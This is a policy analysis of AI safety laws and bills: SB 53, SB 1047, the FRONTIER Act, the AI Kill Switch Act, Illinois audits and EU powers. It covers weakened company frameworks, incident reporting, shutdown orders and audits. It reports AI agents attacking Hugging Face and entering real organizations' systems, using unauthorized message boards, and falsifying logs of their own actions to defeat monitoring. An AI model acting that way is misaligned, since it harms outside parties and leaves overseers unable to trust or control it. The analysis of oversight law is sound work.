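Across twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all material changes.

Companies explained eight of the revisions but did not identify 64 percent of the material changes in them. For about half of those changes, they named the general subject but not what had changed. They left 70 percent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. These rates exclude five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit.

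Six of the revisions date from after SB 53 took effect:

| Company and new version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Not identified in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
| Meta, 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 of 81 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 18 of 21 |
| Naver, 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 17 of 24 |
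| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

xAI's silence is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish a justification if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025, although Zhu does not accuse it of a breach. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

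Some frameworks have also become less specific. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version refers only to "historical rates", though the company said when announcing it that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could try to check whether research had doubled in speed, but the company decides what counts as "substantially" faster.

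Companies' disclosure of changes did not visibly improve after the law took effect. They failed to identify 60 percent of material changes in the explained revisions beforehand and 67 percent afterwards. These figures compare only three revisions with five, so the difference may be chance. Zhu also had no comparison group of similar developers outside the law, and did not judge whether the changes were wise, since a company might drop one test because it has found a better one.

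Zhu also relied on Anthropic's model Claude for much of the coding, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and no second person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu on whether a commitment had weakened, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced.

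### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own frameworks. The first dispute began in February, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

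OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode AI, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

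If a company can decide what its promise means on the day it releases a model, the duty to keep that promise is much weaker. A court might instead read the promise as an ordinary reader would, but no court is known to have ruled on this under SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned before the law took effect that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

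The second dispute depends less on wording. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for cyber offense, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI did publish evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

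OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it apparently should have published a summary. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework.

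These disputes support one argument for requiring transparency first, because the Midas Project found the apparent gaps using only public documents. But they have not shown that finding a gap leads to a penalty. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta later began investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, and the state sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but he has apparently brought no separate case over either complaint.

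### A check on Anthropic's account of its research

Comparing public documents cannot show whether a company describes its own models accurately. In November 2026, METR tested this at Anthropic using internal data the company agreed to share. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

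On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

An understatement does not necessarily break SB 53, because the ban on misleading statements exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The law also did not give METR a right to the data. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The review shows that a published report can make a risk look smaller than the company's internal data suggest, but a single review cannot show how often companies' risk reports are wrong.

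### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. None clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face.

| Event | Further condition | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
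| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A disaster of the size in the law's definition | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke deception, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

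SB 53 requires developers to report only these four kinds of event within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

The state says OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A spokesperson for the office later added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving AI companies.

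That answer does not settle whether the deception clause applied. METR reported on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke, that some agents had falsified entries in the logs of their own actions. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. If it did not apply, the dispute would be over whether the falsified logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not define. OpenAI could point out that METR noticed only small, trial falsifications. The state could reply that the agents were learning to defeat the monitoring the company relied on.

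Official summaries of the law have added to the confusion. Senator Wiener's press release listed major cyberattacks and loss of control as reportable without mentioning injury, although late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Legislature's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty too narrowly, as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception.

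Other incidents also fell outside the law, according to Mission Local. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told legislators at the hearing that the review found three cases in which the company's models had entered the systems of real organizations (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Guru said the incidents affected no customer data. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its models. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

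### What the state has published

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a confidential portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. Its page explaining the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not give the number of reports received. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

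Even that report may reveal little. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. It does not have to cover the summaries of internal risk assessments, so the public may never learn whether companies sent them. The individual reports are exempt from the public records law, although the office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies.

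If the office applies Snow's reading of the law, its report could list no incidents, even though agents from several companies broke into outside systems that year. A count of zero would not show whether companies had ignored the law or had no incidents that met its definition. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

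The missing figures also make it hard to judge whether the law deters anyone. A developer may have postponed a release or tightened a test because breaking a promise had become illegal, but outsiders would not know unless the company or an employee disclosed it.

### Wider definitions and faster reports

OpenAI, which had fought an earlier version of the law, publicly asked California in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI chose to reveal the July attack, which the disclosure rules did not cover.

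Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's incidents and cut the reporting deadlines to 24 hours and one hour. The wider definition matters more, because no deadline applies to an incident outside it. A company will often know little after a day, so officials would have to treat the first report as an alert and expect corrections. SB 53 already lets developers file amended reports.

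Neither change helps if the developer never notices the incident. SB 53's deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic found its three intrusions only when another company's disclosure prompted it to check old logs. Representative Trahan's revisions to the federal FRONTIER Act address this by including incidents that a developer should have known about. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorized message boards in May, so under such a rule an official could ask whether competent monitoring would have detected this before July. Companies would reasonably worry about officials judging them with hindsight, which is a reason for the rule to specify what monitoring is required.

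Trahan's version also covers near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment but failing to get past a second barrier. Such an escape hurts nobody, but it shows that the first barrier is weak, and other developers may use the same one. The drawback is the number of reports. If one test in a thousand produced a near miss, the logs that Anthropic reviewed would have contained 141 of them, compared with three actual intrusions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues already list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make in applying SB 53. A federal office that received reports of near misses from every large developer would need either more staff or a rule limiting reports to cases where a model had defeated at least one working safeguard.

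## Shutdown capability and government orders to stop

Beyond requiring developers to report incidents, a law can require them to be able to stop their models, or it can give the government power to order a stop. People often call both a "kill switch". SB 1047 included the requirement for developers but left the state to ask a court for an injunction. The FRONTIER Act would give the government the power to order a stop, but it doesn't separately require developers to be technically able to comply.

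### SB 1047's full shutdown

Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training, its operation wherever the developer controlled it, and the operation of every derivative the developer controlled.

The clause on training matters because a model can misbehave before it is finished. OpenAI says its agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May 2026. The clause on the model itself covered copies staff used internally as well as those serving customers.

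Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $200,000. That was probably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning is the most common kind.

The bill did not define "controlled". A developer plainly controls a model on its own servers, and probably one on servers it rents. If it has licensed the weights to a cloud company that sells access to the model, control might depend on whether the contract lets the developer cut off the service. The bill also set no time limit for "promptly".

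A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The definition covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California, which could include a hospital network. This clause did not excuse a developer from having a shutdown capability.

Under the bill, a developer's safety protocol had to describe "in detail" the conditions under which the developer would enact a shutdown, and the developer had to implement the protocol as written. The bill set no conditions of its own. A company that promised to shut down any model that copied its own weights to an outside server, and then let such a model run, would have broken the law. A company could have tried to write conditions that would rarely arise, but the separate duty of reasonable care limited how far it could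 go.

### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. For each such customer, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing power, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. Operators had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request.

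This would have been a second way to stop a model if its developer refused or had lost control of its own systems. But the duty depended on how much computing power a customer used, and running a model takes far less than training one. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate each one, so a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 1/500,000 of the training limit. Someone renting a few machines to run a dangerous downloaded model would therefore not have triggered the duty.

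The clause on critical infrastructure applied only to developers. A cluster operator that cut off a customer had no equivalent duty to consider which hospitals or power companies depended on that customer's model.

### The objection from open-model developers

Developers of open models objected that they could not comply with a duty to shut down every copy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone. A law that held the company responsible for stopping those copies would in effect ban publishing the weights of a covered model.

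Lawmakers responded by amending the bill in 2024 to limit the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Under the amended bill, a developer of open models still had to be able to stop its own training runs and servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

The amendment made compliance possible but provided no way to stop a dangerous model after publication. It also reduced what a company had to shut down after giving up control of a model, even though the danger might then be greater. The bill's main protection against dangerous open models was therefore its ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban also covered risk from derivatives, so open developers still had to judge what strangers might do with their weights. The bill gave developers little guidance on how much of that risk was acceptable.

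### What happened to the duty after the veto

SB 53 does not require shutdown capability, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws modeled on it. Lawmakers explained their general approach rather than the lack of a shutdown requirement. Newsom did not single out the requirement in his veto message, and SB 53 followed the working group's emphasis on disclosure.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework does not have to include a promise to shut down a model, but a developer that makes this promise must keep it.

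U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, tried to revive the duty in July 2026 with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Their bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the model down. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous calendar year.

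*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill's text is weaker on throttling, because the department only has to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup. These measures would let a company respond to a small fault without stopping everything, an ability that SB 1047's definition did not require.

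The bill also improves on SB 1047 because it can cover a company that operates a system incorporating a large model, even if another company developed the model. A big cloud service that sold access to someone else's open model would therefore need to be able to stop it. A developer that published weights but offered no hosted service would probably fall outside the bill.

Rep. Ted Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to act, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, but the bill may not cover a similar attack. Its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available to others, which could leave out a model still in internal testing. Its definition of an incident excludes events in "structured testing", and the attack grew out of a test. The government could argue that the agents were no longer in structured testing once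 they broke into another company's servers. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the definitions fit it poorly.

In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. By mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### How a FRONTIER Act emergency order would work

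Section 8 of the U.S. House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, although *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) describes it as a power to suspend deployment. An order could be narrow, for example barring one group of users or allowing a model to run only with a particular safeguard.

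The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger were too imminent to allow them, but would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem soon afterwards.

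| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
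| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten this timetable by requesting a hearing early. The provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that date comes before day 45. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the decision comes by day 31 and the provisional order ends by day 38, unless the Secretary has issued a final order. The Secretary cannot issue the same provisional order again unless the facts are materially different.

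At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information the order is based on, and has the burden of showing that it is supported by "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen, so the department that issued the order is also the first to review it.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. If a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary must decide within 14 days.

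Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of business without ordinary court review if the Secretary never issued a final order. A final order can be challenged in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, not whether they would have made the same decision.

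The reason for this restraint is that a judge who suspended an order in the first week, before anyone had examined the model properly, might allow the harm the order was meant to prevent. The developer's main protections during that period are the hearing and the 45-day limit.

#### How close must the disaster be?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2030 arguably presents that risk today. A developer would answer that Congress would not have used the word "imminent" unless it added something. The developer's reading would limit the power to rare emergencies, while the literal reading would extend it to any model with a serious uncorrected weakness.

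The size of the potential disaster is a firmer limit on emergency orders. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the bill lets the government "see a lot, but still only act on large events". A developer must report even a harmless loss of control, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order only over a risk that meets the bill's casualty or damage threshold.

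#### Limits on other federal powers

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is partly a protection for developers. When export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the company was given none of the steps in the table. Under the bill, a developer could ask a court to strike down an order imposing such controls if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. An administration could still try to avoid section 8 by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign nationals.

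The same clause of the FRONTIER Act would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both. The clause bars reading any other law as authorizing restrictions on these grounds unless that law expressly refers to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it does not mention section 8. Homeland Security might therefore be able to act on smaller incidents but not on the most dangerous ones, so Congress would need to reconcile the two texts.

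### Other powers to order a stop

By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The incident need not have hurt anyone; it would be enough that a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitoring. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's orders, these would have no expiry date, but the company could go directly to a federal appeals court. The department would also have to verify through an audit, inspection or other technical review that the company had obeyed.

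Representative Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act include corrective orders. The full text had not been published by early December, so it is unclear under what conditions officials could issue one. An order to fix a weakness could fill a gap in the July version, which gives officials few options between a verifier's recommendation and an emergency order. It could also do less harm than an order to stop, because customers could keep using the model while the developer repaired it. The SAFE AI Act's outline also includes emergency powers, but there is no bill text to compare.

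Senators discussed a lower bar in September, before their talks stalled. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Combined with the power Stan reported to block unsafe models, this could have put the burden on the developer, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government.

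California's AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her summary does not mention a hearing, a time limit or court review, so any way for a developer to contest an order would have to come from the bill's text. The power to demand information may be as useful as the power to contain an incident, because officials often won't know at first how far it has spread.

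The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause might block AB 1 orders to hand over information, but it does not list orders to contain a model among the subjects it reserves for federal law. California might then be able to stop a model but not to demand the information it needs to decide whether to do so.

The European Commission already has comparable powers. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to get back or disable what customers already have.

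The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments that the provider offers legally binding. To demand measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not require an imminent disaster or a minimum number of casualties, so the Commission has more room to deal with ordinary but widespread faults. The article also has no equivalent of the 45-day and 90-day limits, which leaves providers less certain about how long a restriction will last.

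### A fault in a hospital model

Suppose a very large developer offers a model that 400 hospitals in the United States and Europe use to check drug doses. The model runs on the developer's servers. A year earlier, the developer published the weights of the previous version, and another 50 hospitals run that version on their own machines. A researcher then finds that both versions sometimes recommend ten times the safe dose of a blood thinner.

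The 400 hospitals ask the model about 200,000 doses a day. The fault affects 1 answer in 20,000, or ten a day. Staff catch nine of them, so one patient a day receives a dangerous dose. But the model also catches doctors' mistakes, which prevents three serious injuries a day. Shutting it down completely would prevent one injury a day but allow three. It would be better to disable only its advice on blood thinners.

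| Regime | The model on the developer's servers | The downloaded version |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer must be able to stop it, and must consider the hospitals before doing so | No duty to stop copies it does not control |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois laws | The developer decides, unless its framework contains a relevant promise | No duty to stop it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer must be able to stop it. Homeland Security probably cannot order a stop until the fault has killed ten people or caused $100 million of damage | Outside the developer's reach |
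| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably no emergency order | Probably no emergency order |
| Trahan's revisions; SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on the unpublished text | Depends on the unpublished text |
| AB 1 | Depends on whether the fault counts as a critical safety incident | An order could demand information, but could not recall the copies |
| EU AI Act | The Commission could seek a restriction if the fault amounts to a systemic risk | The Commission could seek an end to downloads, but existing copies would remain |

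The fault falls outside the FRONTIER Act's definition, even though it would injure more than 50 people in two months. The definition requires the injuries to arise from a single incident, and these are separate mistakes in separate hospitals. They also don't fit any of the listed causes of catastrophe. The model is not helping to build a weapon or evading control, and a wrong dose given by accident, with medical staff reviewing it, is not murder or assault. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits better, since it includes serious effects on public health that can spread widely.

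A medical regulator would probably be better placed to act than any of these officials. The US Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of medical devices, and the dosing tool might count as one. The FRONTIER Act would not prevent a recall, because it would not be based on an imminent catastrophic risk.

The case would fall within the FRONTIER Act if the fault were different, for example if the model controlled infusion pumps without human checks and tests showed that a hidden instruction could make it attack the networks of hundreds of hospitals at once. That would be a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a single incident could injure far more than 50 people. The Secretary could serve a provisional order the same day, limited to the model's control of pumps.

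The downloaded version would remain a problem. An emergency order normally extends to modified copies of the model, including any the 50 hospitals have fine-tuned. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind a hospital running its own copy independently. The developer could warn the hospitals and publish a corrected version, but it might not know who they were. The Kill Switch Act suggests falling back on an earlier version, but that would not help here because the earlier version has the same fault.

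### What would show that these tools work

A written shutdown procedure can fail in use. Staff have to know where every copy of the model is running, including copies in internal tests, and their systems for sending the shutdown instruction must still work during an incident. Customers need a way to keep operating without the model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut off OpenAI's agents two days after the attack began. A shutdown capability at OpenAI would have ended the attack sooner only if someone there had recognized what was happening and decided to use it.

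Unannounced drills with an outside observer would provide better evidence than a written plan. They could show how long the last copy took to stop after the instruction, whether the developer found every copy, and whether hospitals and other critical customers switched safely to a backup. An average would not be enough, because if a developer stopped 9,990 of 10,000 agents within five minutes, the ten still running might be the ones that had escaped its monitoring. Some drills should therefore include copies that the responsible staff don't know about.

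Government orders are harder to test because officials should rarely need them. The withdrawal of Anthropic's model in June 2026 shows that the US government can get a model off the market quickly, but not that it can choose the right model or act at the right time. The FRONTIER Act would produce some evidence, since the Secretary would have to publish final orders and report to Congress twice a year on how each case ended. The case for the power would be stronger if later testing confirmed most of the dangers and developers fixed them before the orders lapsed, and weaker if orders were often reversed or came after the damage.

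Officials could practice on past incidents to learn sooner whether they can order a stop in time without also stopping too many harmless tests. An outside group could give them the records of OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026 in the order they became available, mixed with records from harmless tests, without saying which were which. The group could then look at when the officials chose to issue an order and how many harmless tests they stopped.

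## Third-party audits: what is checked and who can be trusted to check

An audit should find a weakness before it becomes an acute danger that needs an emergency order, while the developer can still fix it without stopping the model. Several recent laws and bills call for some kind of outside check, but they differ on what the auditor examines and who chooses them.

### Compliance and adequacy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside check. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk.

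Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a 200-question virology test before every release and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 90 percent. A new model scores 84 percent. The developer logs the score, has the responsible executive sign the release form, and publishes a summary. A compliance auditor who checks all three records finds nothing wrong.

An adequacy assessor would ask why the threshold is 90 percent. The assessor gives the same questions to practicing virologists, who average 60 percent, so the model already outscores the experts whose help a terrorist would want. The assessor also finds that the developer tested the model without web search, although customers will have it. The developer therefore fails the assessment, even though it passes the audit.

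Conversely, a company with the best security in the industry would still break its framework if it promised twelve security drills a year and held ten.

Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy because the auditor compares a company's written promises with its records, and two competent auditors should usually agree. Judging whether the promises are adequate requires a safety standard, and there is no accepted one for catastrophic AI risk. But under SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, companies write their own promises, so a company with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit. Customers and legislators may then trust the company more than they should.

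Checking compliance overlaps with checking whether safeguards are adequate when a statute sets its own standard of safety. The auditor in SB 1047 would have checked whether the developer met its legal duties, which included taking reasonable care and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To do that, the auditor would have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois mandate

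Under the California Legislature's SB 1047, developers would have had to retain an auditor every year from January 2026. A state agency was to write binding rules on auditors' independence, but not until January 2027, so the first audits could have taken place before those rules existed. The public would have received a redacted copy of the audit report, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would have faced a civil penalty.

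Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required developers to hire an outside auditor each year. Legislators removed this requirement before both houses passed the bill in June 2025. The law still does not require an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois was the first state to mandate these audits. The requirement was not especially controversial there. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026. Large developers must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

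The audit covers one section of the Illinois General Assembly's act. That section requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so the auditor apparently has no duty to check whether the developer met it. The auditor would still check any promises about incidents that the developer made in its framework.

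The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This assessment goes somewhat beyond checking whether the developer kept its promises, but it doesn't cover whether those promises are strong enough.

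The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or inspect computer systems.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. This limit is strange, because an official investigating a breach may need the details the developer removed. The act also exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records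 requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If an auditor reviews all of 2028 and delivers the report in March 2029, the public may not learn until April 2029 that the company broke a promise in January 2028. By then the company may have replaced the model several times.

### The federal bill, and a comparison

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act copies much of the Illinois wording, but its yearly compliance audit is narrower, covering only the developer's framework. However, the auditor gets timely access to records, personnel and systems as well as documents, so an auditor who doubted a test log could question the engineer who ran the test.

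The federal bill also separates the two kinds of check. It would require a compliance audit for every large developer and add an adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones. In the virology example, a very large developer would have to defend its 90 percent threshold to the verifier, while other large developers would not have to defend the same threshold to anyone outside the company unless federal minimum requirements for frameworks covered the point.

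The bill is inconsistent about who may see the audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the US attorney general only a redacted version. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full text. The Under Secretary would therefore probably receive the whole report, while the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits, might not.

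| Text | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer | Developer | Unredacted materials, as necessary | Public: redacted copy. Attorney general: full copy on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Public and officials: redacted copy |
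| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | Public and attorney general: redacted copy. Under Secretary: apparently the full text |
| AB 1, embedded evaluators | State | Not specified in the sponsor's summary | Not specified in the sponsor's summary | Not specified in the sponsor's summary |
| EU code of practice, external evaluation | Developer | Developer, in practice | The model, with enough access to test it | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |

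Both the Illinois act and the federal bill forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. Neither text stops the auditor from selling consulting services to the developer, limits how many years an auditor may serve the same developer, or makes the auditor's staff wait before taking a job there.

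### Evaluators inside the company

California's AB 1 would have the state, rather than the developer, choose the evaluators. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers above the bill's spending threshold. An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously instead of reviewing its files once a year.

The idea gained official support quickly. In October, Johnson reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. The month before, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*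 (Governor of California, 2026), the resulting recommendations include mandatory independent testing, and Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets would let companies choose their private regulators. Mowshowitz, who reports that California's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring AB 1, sees the bill as carrying out the recommendations.

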